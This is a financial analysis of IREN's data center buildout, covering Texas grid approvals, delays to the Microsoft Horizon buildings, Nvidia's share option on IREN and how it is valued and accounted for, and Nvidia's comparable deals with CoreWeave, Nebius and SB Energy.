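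Sites with a live grid connection make up 2,310 of the original 5,000 megawatts, or 46 percent. Texas accounts for 55 percent, so the plan depends heavily on that state's grid and politics.

### What "secured" means

IREN (2026) explained in September that it adds a project to its announced portfolio once it has signed a grid connection agreement. Such an agreement gives a site the right to draw a certain amount of power, subject to conditions. IREN still has to buy the electricity.

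By IREN's definition, the power for Bundey, about 78 miles northeast of Adelaide, was secured in June 2026, at least a year and a half before any of it can flow. The connection agreement reserves four 330,000-volt connection points at the utility's substation, which IREN (2026) expects to support 800 megawatts without upgrades to the wider network. The company still needs regulatory approvals and has to meet the agreement's other conditions. In the meantime, it plans to begin early site work and order equipment.

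IREN warns investors that power at its secured sites could be "materially less than initially expected" or arrive too late. This is a real possibility because utilities sometimes limit how quickly a new customer can increase its demand, and IREN says these limits may not fit its construction schedule. If a utility let a 600-megawatt site add only 100 megawatts a year, the site would take six years to reach full power, however quickly IREN built it.

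"Secured" is a stricter label than some others in the industry. IREN's 5 gigawatts excludes more than 35 gigawatts of projects that have not reached a connection agreement, which 金融界 described as speculative.

### From land to revenue

A developer first needs land near a high-voltage line. IREN has more than 30,000 acres, about ten times what 5 gigawatts would need at the density of Nvidia's example site, so it is unlikely to run short of land.

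The grid operator or local utility then studies the request for power. Its engineers model the network with the new data center running at full load and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another fails. If so, somebody has to pay for an upgrade, which can add years to the project. IREN's 35 gigawatts of speculative projects are at this step or earlier.

The next step is the connection agreement, which sets how much power the site may draw, from what date, and who pays for the equipment. Kiowa, Bundey, Sweetwater 2 and probably the Spanish sites have reached this step but do not yet have a working substation for a data center.

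The next step is the substation. Its large transformers have long waiting lists, so developers often order them before they have a customer. Sweetwater 1 completed this step in the spring.

Builders can put up the halls and install the cooling systems while other crews finish the substation. The first part of Sweetwater 1 is at this stage, as are Horizon 5 and 6 at Childress. IREN also plans new liquid-cooled halls at its three British Columbia sites, which have some spare power.

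Once a hall has power and cooling, technicians bring in the GPUs, connect the pipes and network cables, and run the machines under heavy load to find faulty parts. Horizon 2 was going through these tests in August.

Finally, the customer runs its own tests and accepts the cluster. Horizon 1 and many of the GPUs in British Columbia have reached this point and are earning money. In its August results, IREN told investors to expect revenue to build up over the months after it delivers each data center.

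The 60 megawatts for Nvidia's cloud contract are well advanced because they are in existing halls at Childress. A delay at Sweetwater or Kiowa would have little effect on that contract but could hold up the 5-gigawatt plan for years.

### Sweetwater and the Texas grid

Sweetwater is the most important site in the 5-gigawatt plan because it makes up 40 percent of the capacity and the companies intend it to be the flagship. IREN is building 300 grid megawatts there, 15 percent of the campus, and aims to deliver them in the last quarter of 2027. It has given only a general date of 2028 onward for further capacity.

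The campus connects to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. Developers have asked ERCOT for far more power than it could supply. Raman (2026), in *Soluna's 166 MW ERCOT 'Base Load' Win*, put the requests from data centers and other large users at 438 gigawatts, with nearly 90 percent still under study. ERCOT's peak demand in August 2023 was about 85 gigawatts.

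ERCOT used to study each large project separately. This works badly with hundreds of projects, because the result for one depends on which nearby projects go ahead. If a developer cancels, engineers may have to redo the studies for all the projects nearby. ERCOT therefore created Batch Zero, a transitional process that assesses many projects together.

Some projects enter Batch Zero as "Base Load", which means that ERCOT accepts their earlier studies, lets them keep the capacity those studies assigned, and does not assess them again. Suppose the lines in one area can carry another 1,500 megawatts, and four projects there each want 600. If one of them is Base Load, it keeps its 600 megawatts, and the other three have to share the remaining 900 or wait for new lines.

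On September 8, IREN announced that ERCOT had conditionally included both Sweetwater sites as Base Load. Management had told investors in February to expect a place in Batch Zero. *Texas Greenlights 2GW Data Center Without Naming the Grid's Cost* (Raman, 2026) reports that IREN's shares still rose 7 percent on the news.

The condition matters because ERCOT is still verifying projects and asking developers for information. IREN's announcement described the classifications as "subject to ongoing approval processes". If ERCOT changes them, Sweetwater 2 would probably be affected more, since it might then have to compete with other projects for the same lines. Sweetwater 1 should be safer because it has a live substation and a building under construction.

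Raman called Batch Zero "a queue sorting, not a power purchase" and doubted that anyone had committed to building the lines and substations Sweetwater needs. That doubt is fair for Sweetwater 2 but too strong for Sweetwater 1, where IREN's substation is already working.

Raman's other complaint is stronger. IREN has not published the length of its grid agreements, the deposits it has paid, the fees for leaving early or the minimum amount of power it must pay for. A high minimum could be expensive. For example, if IREN had to pay for 60 percent of the 2,000 megawatts from 2028, it would be paying for 1,200 megawatts while using only 300.

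Raman also wrote that data center operators were pricing grid access at nearly $25 million per megawatt. At that price, the connections at Sweetwater alone would be worth $50 billion, almost six times IREN's market value in early November. Raman seems to have confused this figure with the annual rent for computing that IREN was negotiating in August.

### The audit and the proposed moratorium

Texas has long been an easy place to build data centers, but in 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers going through ERCOT's connection process. He also halted new data center permits until the audit was complete, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*, and ERCOT expected to finish it by December.

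The industry has mostly tried to cooperate. Patel (2026) reported in August, in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*, that more operators, including Skybox Datacenters and the Bitcoin miner Mara, had agreed to follow the governor's standards. Power companies had also endorsed the batch approach to grid studies.

In May, IREN was already warning investors that ERCOT's new approval process could delay its projects. By August, it had added the governor's audit, political intervention and local opposition to its list of possible causes of delay.

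An audit could help IREN if it removes projects that are unlikely to go ahead. A developer with no land or money can hold a place in the queue and make the grid look fuller than it is. IREN has a working substation at Sweetwater and more than 20 months of operation or construction at Childress. Its earlier-stage Texas projects are more exposed to an audit, because some are also in Batch Zero but do not yet have connection agreements.

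The state's incoming governor, who takes office in January 2027, has proposed a moratorium on data centers. The effect on IREN would depend on what it covered. A ban on new grid connections would threaten Sweetwater 2 but might make Childress and Sweetwater 1 more valuable, since competitors could not easily build nearby. A ban on new construction would be much worse, because it could block the 1,100 megawatts at Sweetwater 1 that IREN has not started building, even though the substation is ready. Under either ban, the existing halls for the Nvidia contract would probably be the safest part of IREN's Texas business.

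### Horizon 1 and the three buildings after it

IREN's best evidence that it can build a modern AI data center is Horizon 1, the first of four buildings at Childress for Microsoft. IREN broke ground in June 2025, five months before it signed the Microsoft contract, and delivered the building in August 2026. By IREN's count, it took 14 months to get from groundbreaking to testing the GPUs, compared with an industry benchmark of 18 months for construction alone. The August date matches both that count and IREN's own results, although 金融界 gave the completion date as November 2026.

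IREN built Horizon 1 quickly by industry standards, but well behind its own original target of late 2025. A customer choosing between developers may care most about the 14-month build time, while an investor relying on IREN's forecasts should probably give more weight to the missed date.

IREN's operating IT power rose from 41 to 93 megawatts between June and September, and Horizon 1 supplied 50 of the 52 megawatts added.

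IREN still had to finish Horizon 2, 3 and 4. In May it said that all four Horizon buildings were on track for delivery by the end of the year. In August it was testing Horizon 2 and was in the late stages of building Horizon 3 and 4. It still expected to deliver all three between October and December. As of early November, there were no reports that it had handed over any of them.

On November 5, IREN moved its $4 billion ARR target to January 31, 2027, or the end of February at the latest, citing a customer's design change and the timing of suppliers' deliveries. The January date had not changed when EconoTimes reported on it on December 4.

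The three unfinished Horizon buildings account for about half of the additional ARR IREN needs to reach its target. IREN had $1 billion of operating ARR in November, and each building should add about $485 million, so finishing all three would bring the total to roughly $2.5 billion. The other $1.5 billion has to come from GPUs for other customers, even if Microsoft accepts every building on time.

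A one-month delay across the three buildings would postpone about $120 million of revenue. IREN may earn that money at the end of the contract, if the five years start when Microsoft accepts each building. But it would still have to pay interest and staff in the meantime, and late delivery can lead to penalties or let the customer end the contract.

The cause of the delay therefore matters. Construction contracts usually give the builder extra time when the customer changes the design, and IREN would then owe little or nothing for that part of the delay. Builders are more often responsible for delays caused by a supplier's late parts. IREN has not said which customer asked for the change or how much of the delay each cause accounts for. The customer is most likely Microsoft, because all the Horizon buildings still under construction for 2026 are for its use.

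### The link to Microsoft's spending

In late October, Microsoft reported that it had spent about $5 billion less than it expected in the quarter to September, because data center capacity it planned to rent was not ready. It did not name the companies responsible. The Information then reported that IREN was one of them, according to now財經's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*. People familiar with the matter said that delays at Childress had led Microsoft to postpone spending planned for that quarter.

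Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026), so the $5 billion shortfall was about 10 percent of the original plan. The Information's sources did not say how much of it came from IREN, but the contract's size gives a rough limit. Microsoft includes some long leases in its capital spending and records them when they begin. The IREN contract is worth $9.7 billion for four buildings, or about $2.4 billion each. If Microsoft treats it as such a lease and expected one more building by September, IREN could account for up to about half of the shortfall, and the other providers would account for the rest.

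Reports differ on whether the $5 billion affects only that quarter. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reported that Microsoft had cut its full-year forecast by that amount, and that Business Insider had investigated the delays using satellite images. A delay of only two months would move Microsoft's spending from one quarter to the next without changing the annual total. A lower annual forecast would mean Microsoft had canceled some projects or expected them to slip past June 2027, when its fiscal year ends.

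The Information also reported that higher borrowing costs were putting pressure on IREN. These costs probably did not cause the delay to the Microsoft buildings, because IREN had already arranged financing for the GPUs at about 6 percent and pays for the buildings in cash. Higher interest rates are a bigger problem for the sites it has yet to finance.

IREN's account and the press reports can both be true, since Microsoft may have asked for a design change that delayed the buildings, and then spent less because of the delay. But EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reported that the work could take "weeks or months longer", which allows for a longer delay than IREN's limit of the end of February.

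IREN's shares fell after the reports and were down about 9 percent on the morning of November 5, according to *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay* (Moadel, 2026), which also mentioned the political threat to data centers. They closed down 17 percent, then recovered a little over 6 percent after IREN published its results that evening. Nebius and CoreWeave, two other neoclouds, also fell, so investors were not worried about IREN alone.

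Microsoft's next decisions may matter more to IREN than a two-month delay. According to now財經, Bloomberg reported that some senior Microsoft executives regretted the company's deals with neoclouds. It also reported that Microsoft was reducing its involvement in projects with IREN, Nebius and Nscale, leaving those it considered risky, and debating whether to sign new neocloud contracts. In October it had pulled out of a plan to rent a British data center from Nscale after delays in connecting the site to the grid.

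There is no report that Microsoft has canceled any of its contract with IREN, and Microsoft would struggle to find the same computing elsewhere during a shortage. But Microsoft accounts for 47 percent of IREN's backlog. If it became reluctant to sign another contract, IREN would need other customers for Sweetwater, and lenders would probably charge more to finance GPUs for most of those customers.

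### The pace IREN needs

IREN has ordered GPUs for another 0.3 gigawatts of IT power and has the money to complete that phase. It still needs part of the funding for the rest of the 0.8 gigawatts.

IREN would have to add about 47 IT megawatts a month to go from 93 in September 2026 to 800 by the end of 2027. That is nearly one Horizon building a month for 15 months. The company can work on many buildings at once, and its crews should get faster with practice, but it had delivered only one building by early November.

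Even if IREN reached and kept that pace, it would not finish the full 5 gigawatts until about mid-2032. Kiowa, Spain and most of Sweetwater would have to receive power on time, and IREN would need customers and financing for about 2,500 more IT megawatts after 2027.

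## Nvidia's option to buy 30 million IREN shares at $70

How fast IREN builds also affects the share option, because Nvidia can exercise the whole option only after IREN has deployed 600,000 Nvidia GPUs. Even then, Nvidia would need a reason to pay $70 a share. The shares were trading at $14.48 on December 7, 2026, according to *Hold IREN Between $11.50 and $17* (Sirois, 2026).

### The known terms

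Nvidia's right to buy 30 million ordinary shares at $70 each lasts five years, so it should expire around May 2031. IREN sold the right directly to Nvidia in a private placement instead of making a public offering. Unless a company registers privately placed shares with the US securities regulator, the buyer normally has to hold them for at least six months before selling them on the open market.

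IREN said in its May 7 filing that the 30 million shares are "subject to certain adjustments". Clauses like this normally stop a share split from changing the value of the deal. If IREN split each share into two, for example, Nvidia could buy 60 million shares at $35, and the full purchase would still cost $2.1 billion.

The purchase is also subject to regulatory limits, which IREN did not describe. US antitrust law is likely one of them, since a buyer often has to notify the government before acquiring a large block of voting shares. Australian takeover law is less likely to matter because it normally restricts purchases that take a buyer above 20 percent of a company, and Nvidia would own about 7 percent.

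On a plain reading, the 600,000-GPU condition Roberts described in May includes GPUs that IREN installs for Microsoft and its other customers, because he did not limit it to GPUs that Nvidia rents.

### What IREN has not disclosed

IREN did not give the vesting steps in its May filings or its August results announcement. The simplest arrangement would be proportional, with Nvidia gaining the right to buy 50 shares for each GPU that IREN deploys. The agreement could instead have a few large milestones, and Nvidia might then be unable to buy any shares until IREN reached the first one. The calculations below assume proportional vesting.

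It is also unclear what counts as a deployed GPU. IREN could count a GPU when it arrives, when it starts running or when a customer accepts it. A Blackwell GPU also contains two large chips in one package, and Nvidia has at times counted each chip as a separate GPU. Under that definition, 300,000 packages would be enough. If each package is one GPU, and those IREN already had in May are included, IREN had probably deployed about 42,000 by the end of September. That would be 7 percent of the total and would let Nvidia buy about 2.1 million shares.

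It is also unclear whether Nvidia can use the option without paying cash. Many agreements allow a cashless exercise, in which the holder gives up part of the option to pay for the rest. If IREN's shares were at $120, Nvidia's gain on 30 million shares would be $1.5 billion. It could take that gain as 12.5 million shares, and IREN would receive no cash. IREN's reference to "aggregate gross proceeds of approximately $2.1bn" suggests that it expects cash but does not rule out a cashless exercise.

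IREN has not said whether Nvidia may sell the option, or what would happen to it if another company bought IREN. In a takeover, the unvested part might lapse, vest at once or pass to the new owner. Some agreements also require the buyer to pay the holder for the time left on the option. Under such a term, Nvidia could receive money even if the takeover price was well below $70.

The most valuable undisclosed term could be an exercise price that falls if IREN later sells new shares for less, which matters because IREN sells new shares often. If Nvidia had the strongest form of this protection and IREN sold shares at $15, Nvidia could also buy at $15, saving $1.65 billion on 30 million shares. Nvidia probably does not have this protection, because such terms are more common when a small company is desperate for money than in a partnership like this one.

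### What Nvidia could gain

The table shows what Nvidia would gain, before tax, by buying shares at $70 and selling them at the market price. Vesting of a quarter of the shares corresponds to 150,000 GPUs, the number in IREN's plan for 2026.

| Share price | Gain if fully vested (30 million shares) | Gain if one-quarter vested (7.5 million shares) | Cash IREN would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | None | None | None |
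| $70 | None | None | Probably none |
| $120 | $1.5 billion | $375 million | $2.1 billion, or $525 million if one-quarter vested |

At a share price of $18, exercising the full option would cost Nvidia $1.56 billion more than buying the same shares on the market. At $70, the cost would be the same either way, and Nvidia would have little reason to exercise the option.

Even at a share price of $120, the gain would be small next to Nvidia's income from selling the chips, at $2,500 for each of the 600,000 GPUs. IREN is paying about $76,000 per GPU for the Microsoft systems, including networking and other equipment, and $2,500 is roughly 3 percent of that. Nvidia shares the $76,000 with Dell and others, but it keeps about three-quarters of its own revenue as gross profit, so it would want IREN to deploy more GPUs even without the option.

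Even a share price above $70 would not bring IREN the $2.1 billion quickly. IREN pays no dividends, so Nvidia would miss no payments by waiting. It could earn $84 million a year on the money at 4 percent interest, and it could still decide not to buy if the shares fell again. Holders of options on shares without dividends usually do best to wait until close to expiry, which is in 2031 for this option. Nvidia might buy earlier if it wanted voting rights or wanted to help IREN through a cash shortage, but it would give up the interest and the chance to change its mind.

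### The share price from May to December

The day after the announcement, IREN's shares closed 13 percent below $70. Google's market data, which seem to date from after the August results, show them between $40.50 and $42.18. Most of the remaining value disappeared in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Distance below $70 |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | $61.20 | 13% |
| Probably after August 27 | $40.50–42.18 | 40–42% |
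| November 5 | $18.03 | 74% |
| About November 8 | $21.64 | 69% |
| December 7 | $14.48 | 79% |

IREN closed at $18.03 on November 5, after the reports linking it to Microsoft's delayed spending. The shares recovered after the results that evening but soon fell further. *IREN-Aktie* (2026), a German article of December 3, put the recent low at about €10.35, or roughly $12, and described a strong rebound. That rebound was already fading by December 7, when the shares were at $14.48 after falling 11 percent in a single session.

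IREN's share price fell 76 percent between May 8 and December 7, taking its market value from about $20 billion to about $5.8 billion. Sirois blamed the delays at Childress, the rising debt and share count, and doubts about how IREN will pay for the rest of this fiscal year's construction. IREN's cash had dropped from $5.9 billion at the end of June to $3.5 billion. These explanations fit the timing reasonably well, since the shares fell sharply after the August spending forecast and again after the Microsoft reports. Other neoclouds' shares also fell in November, so part of the decline probably reflects weaker confidence in the whole industry.

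IREN's highest share price in the year to December 7 was $70.71. Even at that price, a fully vested option would have gained Nvidia only about $21 million.

### Why the option still has some value

With IREN shares at $14.48, no sensible buyer would use an option to buy them at $70. For the $2.1 billion that Nvidia would pay IREN for 30 million shares, it could in theory buy 145 million from other investors, more than a third of the company. Such a large purchase would push the price up, but Nvidia would still get far more than 30 million shares. IREN therefore can't expect the option to provide any of the $6 billion missing from its funding plan.

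The option still has value because Nvidia has more than four years left to use it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance the shares will be at $120 in 2031 and a 90 percent chance they will be below $70. Nvidia would gain $50 a share in the first case and lose nothing in the second. Its average gain would be $5 a share, or $150 million on 30 million shares.

The Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to value options, does this calculation for a range of future prices. It uses the current share price, the exercise price, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility, which measures how widely the share price swings over a year. With an interest rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 60 to 80 percent, the full option would have been worth about $850 million to $1.1 billion on May 7, but only $65 million to $135 million on December 7.

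These estimates are rough. They treat the option as fully vested, so the true values should be lower, and nobody knows how volatile IREN's shares will be over several years. A high volatility figure seems reasonable because, according to Sirois, the shares have tended to move more than four times as much as the overall market. Higher volatility makes an option more valuable because the holder benefits from a big rise but does not have to buy after a big fall.

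Nvidia would have no reason to buy unless IREN's share price rose to almost five times its December level. The companies could agree to lower the exercise price, though there is no report that they have discussed this. With an exercise price of $20, for example, IREN would be more likely to receive cash, but no more than $600 million. Its other shareholders would also give up more of any recovery in the share price.

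### How much Nvidia would own

IREN had 398,557,846 shares, according to the latest count Sirois gives. If Nvidia bought all 30 million new shares, the total would rise to about 428.6 million and Nvidia would own 7.0 percent. An existing 1 percent stake would shrink to 0.93 percent. If only one-quarter of the option vested and Nvidia bought those shares, it would own 1.8 percent.

A 7 percent stake would make Nvidia an important shareholder but not give it control. The investment firm BlackRock held about 14.7 million shares in September, roughly half as many as Nvidia could buy.

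The other shareholders would lose less than 7 percent of the value of their shares, because IREN would receive $70 for each new share. At a market price of $120, IREN's existing shares would be worth $47.8 billion. Adding Nvidia's $2.1 billion and dividing by the larger number of shares gives $116.50 a share, so each existing share would lose $3.50, or about 3 percent. In practice, the share price would probably have reflected the option well before Nvidia used it.

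IREN's other share sales have diluted its shareholders much more than Nvidia's option would. The company had 258.1 million shares on June 30, 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q*. It has since issued about 140 million more, nearly five times the number in Nvidia's option. Holders of its convertible notes could also receive many shares.

Existing shareholders therefore have reason to hope that Nvidia buys. To raise $2.1 billion at $14.48 a share, IREN would have to issue 145 million shares instead of 30 million, and the new investors would own 27 percent of the company.

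Each new share also makes $70 harder to reach. In May, when IREN had roughly 320 million shares, a price of $70 meant a market value of about $22.5 billion, and with the current number of shares it means almost $28 billion. Selling another 100 million shares to pay for GPUs would bring Nvidia's option closer to full vesting, but IREN would then have to be worth about $35 billion before the option was worth using.

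### How much of the 5 gigawatts full vesting needs

IREN planned to have 150,000 GPUs in 2026 in data centers with 480 megawatts of grid power, or 3.2 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 600,000 GPUs would need 1.92 gigawatts, about 38 percent of the 5-gigawatt plan. Nvidia could therefore obtain its full option even if IREN never built most of the planned capacity.

The true figure is probably higher, because the 2026 plan includes many air-cooled GPUs in old mining halls. About 74,000 GPUs were to go into 180 megawatts of air-cooled space, or 2.4 kilowatts each. The other 76,000 or so are for Microsoft's liquid-cooled buildings, which take up 300 megawatts, or 3.9 kilowatts each. IREN's large future sites will be liquid-cooled. If it adds 450,000 GPUs at 3.9 kilowatts each after completing the 2026 plan, it will need about 2.3 gigawatts in total.

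Newer chips could raise the total again. IREN said in May that it was designing Sweetwater 1 for chips such as Vera Rubin. Nvidia's latest rack designs hold 72 GPUs and draw 198 to 330 kilowatts, or 2.8 to 4.6 kilowatts per GPU before cooling and losses. The table uses IREN's usual ratio of 1.5 grid megawatts per IT megawatt, except in the last row, which uses the density of Nvidia's example site.

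| Assumption | Grid power for 600,000 GPUs | Share of 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the 2026 plan | 1.9 gigawatts | 38% |
| 2026 plan, then Microsoft's density | 2.3 gigawatts | 45% |
| 2026 plan, then new racks at 198 kilowatts | 2.3 gigawatts | 47% |
| 2026 plan, then new racks at 330 kilowatts | 3.6 gigawatts | 71% |
| 2026 plan, then Nvidia's example site | 1.6 gigawatts | 31% |

The figure in the last row is low because the example site relies on MaxLPS and needs little electricity for cooling. IREN would have to run its sites the same way to match it.

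Vesting depends on the number of GPUs, regardless of their computing power. If each new GPU did twice the work of an old one, IREN could supply the same amount of computing with half as many, but half as much of Nvidia's option would vest. IREN also has to buy more expensive machines to reach the same number. At the $76,000 per GPU it is paying for the Microsoft systems, the 450,000 GPUs beyond the 2026 plan would cost about $34 billion.

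IREN could still reach 600,000 GPUs before the option expires. Its target of 0.8 gigawatts of IT power by the end of 2027 would give it about 340,000 GPUs at Microsoft's density. If it kept adding 47 megawatts of IT power a month after that, it would reach 600,000 in the spring of 2029. With the racks that use the most power, it would get there in the autumn of 2030, about eight months before the deadline. IREN has not yet shown that it can build at this pace, but the $70 share price looks like the harder condition to meet.

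### If Nvidia had bought shares in May

Nvidia could have bought new shares from IREN immediately, as it has with some other data-center operators. At the May 7 closing price of $56.85, $2.1 billion would have bought about 37 million shares. By December 7, those shares would have been worth $535 million, a loss of nearly $1.6 billion.

With the option, Nvidia avoided that loss and has lost at most what it paid for the right. IREN's May 7 filing does not include that price.

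IREN's shareholders and lenders pay for the land, buildings and chips, and they lose money if customers leave or a project fails. If the shares rise far above $70, Nvidia takes part of the gain without having shared that risk.

The timing of the cash is also worse for IREN than it would have been with a direct purchase. That would have provided $2.1 billion in May, before very heavy spending. IREN needs cash most when its shares are low, but Nvidia has a reason to exercise the option only when they are above $70, and at that price IREN could easily raise money from other investors.

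IREN's accounts for the quarter to June include $2,112 million from new shares. That money must have come from investors other than Nvidia, because too few GPUs had been deployed for Nvidia to use its whole option. The amount is easily mistaken for the $2.1 billion Nvidia would pay for all 30 million shares.

Roberts presented the vesting condition as a strength on the May call, saying that Nvidia's capital was "directly tied to execution" and that Nvidia "wins as we deliver". The condition does give Nvidia a reason to help IREN obtain chips and customers, since Nvidia gains more rights by doing so. But deploying a GPU only allows Nvidia to invest and does not oblige it to. In the joint release, Nvidia listed its expectations for the investment rights among the forward-looking statements, which cover plans that might not work out.

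IREN's problems would also matter more to Nvidia if it held shares instead of an option. If it had lost $1.6 billion on shares, it might push management to spend less or delay a risky site. With IREN's share price far below the option's $70 exercise price, Nvidia has little more to lose on the option and would gain most from an aggressive expansion that happened to succeed. It also sells the chips for such an expansion. Nvidia's interests are therefore closer to those of IREN's most optimistic shareholders than to those of IREN's lenders.

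The option brought IREN engineering help and introductions to customers from Nvidia, and it probably also helped IREN win the $3.4 billion cloud contract. The publicity may also have helped IREN sell $3 billion of convertible notes a week later. IREN gave up only gains above $70 a share, and so far there have been almost none.

### Accounting for the option

A company that gives a customer shares or options is in effect offering a discount. If a business sells a machine for $100 and gives the buyer $10 of its own shares, it has really sold the machine for $90. The US accounting standard for revenue, ASC 606, generally requires companies to record the sale that way. If the customer supplies something separate in return, such as engineering services, the company records the fair value of those services as a purchase, and only the value of the shares or options above that amount reduces its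 revenue.

Nvidia is a customer of IREN, and Davis Polk connected the option with the cloud contract, so IREN will quite likely account for the option as a reduction in revenue. IREN could argue that part of the option pays for help with data center design. Because vesting depends on how many Nvidia GPUs IREN deploys, accountants could also treat part of the option as an extra cost of buying the GPUs. The right treatment depends on the contracts, including what Nvidia has promised in them.

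Companies generally measure such an award at its value on the day they grant it and estimate how much of it will probably vest. If IREN valued the full option at $900 million in May, expected all of it to vest and deducted the whole amount from the Nvidia contract's revenue, that revenue would fall from $3.4 billion to $2.5 billion over five years, or from $680 million to $500 million a year. If IREN expected only a quarter to vest, revenue would be $635 million a year. Nvidia would pay the same cash in both cases.

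The later fall in the share price normally would not reduce this charge, because the charge is based on the option's value in May. IREN could therefore deduct the discount for five years even if Nvidia never exercises the option.

IREN's August results announcement has no separate line for the option. Its balance sheet for June 30 shows only $61.7 million of "other liabilities", far less than the estimated value of the full option in May. IREN has probably recorded the option as shareholders' equity, or recorded only a small part of it so far. If the option were a liability, IREN would have to revalue it every quarter, and a falling share price would produce a paper profit.

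Any discount will reduce reported revenue but not IREN's ARR, which IREN says leaves out the effects of accounting rules. The Nvidia contract could therefore add $0.7 billion to ARR in 2027 but noticeably less to a full year's reported revenue.

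## Nvidia's stakes in CoreWeave, Nebius and other data-center operators

Earlier in 2026, Nvidia made two deals similar to the IREN one. It invested $2 billion in the neocloud CoreWeave in January and $2 billion in another, Nebius, in March. Each company planned to build more than 5 gigawatts of capacity. Nvidia paid both at the start, whereas IREN has yet to receive any of its $2.1 billion.

### CoreWeave

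CoreWeave has been listed on Nasdaq since March 2025. On January 26, 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced that Nvidia had bought $2 billion of its Class A shares at $87.20 each. CoreWeave issued 22,935,780 new shares directly to Nvidia, according to the investor news service Fintool, so the money went to the company, not other shareholders. Nvidia already owned part of CoreWeave, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) called the purchase the latest of the circular deals that had raised fears of a bubble.

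Nvidia paid close to the market price, but Fintool's figures conflict on whether it paid slightly more or slightly less. Fintool put the price about 5 percent below the previous Friday's close, which implies a close of about $92. It also reported that the shares rose roughly 10 percent on Monday to around $93, which implies a close of about $85 and a small premium. The discount is more likely, because companies selling a large block of shares privately usually have to accept a little less than the market price.

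The companies said they intended to use Nvidia's financial strength to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and "shell", the industry's word for a data center building without its computers. Nvidia would also test CoreWeave's software, aiming to include it in designs for other customers.

CoreWeave's target is firmer than IREN's because it sets a minimum and a date, "more than 5 gigawatts" by 2030, while Nvidia and IREN wrote "up to 5 gigawatts" and "over time". But neither Nvidia nor CoreWeave has to meet the CoreWeave target. CoreWeave warned investors that the plan depended on further agreements and orders, which the companies might never complete.

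Nvidia was also a customer of CoreWeave before it bought the new shares. An earlier deal, which CoreWeave announced in September 2025, requires Nvidia until April 2032 to buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to anyone else. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the deal as a $6.3 billion order for cloud infrastructure, but it works more like insurance. If it covered capacity worth $1 billion a year and other customers rented 90 percent of that, Nvidia would pay $100 million for the rest. It would pay nothing if they rented all of it.

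Under its contract with IREN, Nvidia pays about $680 million a year for machines that IREN reserves for it. IREN can count on that income if it delivers the service, whereas CoreWeave gets the most help from Nvidia when demand is weak. But IREN has to buy $1.6 billion of hardware before it earns any rent from Nvidia, while CoreWeave could spend the $2 billion from its share sale immediately.

By October, CoreWeave probably could not have raised that money so cheaply. Its shares, like those of Nebius and IREN, fell by 15 to 20 percent in a week, and the yield on its bonds rose above 15 percent, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). Investors were demanding a much higher return to lend to CoreWeave. At 15 percent, borrowing $2 billion would cost $300 million a year in interest.

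CoreWeave is still a much larger business than IREN. *Could IREN Become the Next Nvidia-Backed AI Winner?* (Jadeja, 2026) put CoreWeave's backlog at $104 billion in September, about five times what IREN reported in November.

### Nebius

Nebius is an Amsterdam-based cloud company that emerged from the Russian internet group Yandex after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On March 11, 2026, it announced that Nvidia would invest $2 billion. Nebius planned to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030, and Nvidia would provide hardware, design materials and technical reviews.

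Nvidia bought pre-funded warrants instead of ordinary shares. A pre-funded warrant is a right to receive shares for which the buyer has already paid almost the full price. Nvidia's warrants cover 21,065,936 shares at an exercise price of $0.0001 each, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026). Nvidia paid about $2 billion up front and needs to pay only another $2,107 to exercise all the warrants.

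Investors often use this form to put in money without immediately holding more voting shares, for example because of an ownership limit. Nvidia also agreed not to sell for six months.

Nvidia's investment in Nebius is riskier than its IREN option, although the press calls both "warrants". If Nebius shares fell to $20, Nvidia would have lost almost $1.6 billion of the $2 billion it invested. It could leave the IREN option unused if IREN shares fell to that price, and keep the $2.1 billion it would have spent on them.

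Nvidia paid about $94.94 for each Nebius share. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026) reported that the shares were up 15 percent at $110.82 on the morning of the announcement, so they must have closed at about $96.40 the day before. Nvidia paid 1.5 percent less than that closing price, and within hours it had a paper gain of about $330 million, much of it from the news of its own investment.

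### A guarantee for OpenAI's landlord

In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to support a far larger project without paying anything upfront. SB Energy, a data center developer, is building a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and will lease it to OpenAI. Nvidia has promised to cover part of the rent and power payments if OpenAI defaults, up to $105 billion.

The campus would have about 4.25 gigawatts of IT power. IREN's entire 5-gigawatt plan would supply about 3.3 gigawatts on the same measure.

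Nvidia (2026) set out the terms in its filing for the quarter to July 26. SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases, each with a 20-year lease. Nvidia's guarantee for a phase generally takes effect when that phase's lease starts, and the amount should fall as OpenAI pays its rent. If the phases were equal, each would add about $11.7 billion to Nvidia's maximum exposure. If that amount fell evenly over the lease, Nvidia would owe at most $5.8 billion on a phase if OpenAI stopped paying after ten years.

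A landlord can borrow more easily when a company with excellent credit backs the tenant. Nvidia's support ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site.

In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Equipping it once would cost roughly $145 billion at IREN's recent equipment cost of about $34 million per IT megawatt, and OpenAI would probably replace much of that equipment during a 20-year lease. Nvidia is therefore risking a large but unlikely loss for a very good chance of large sales.

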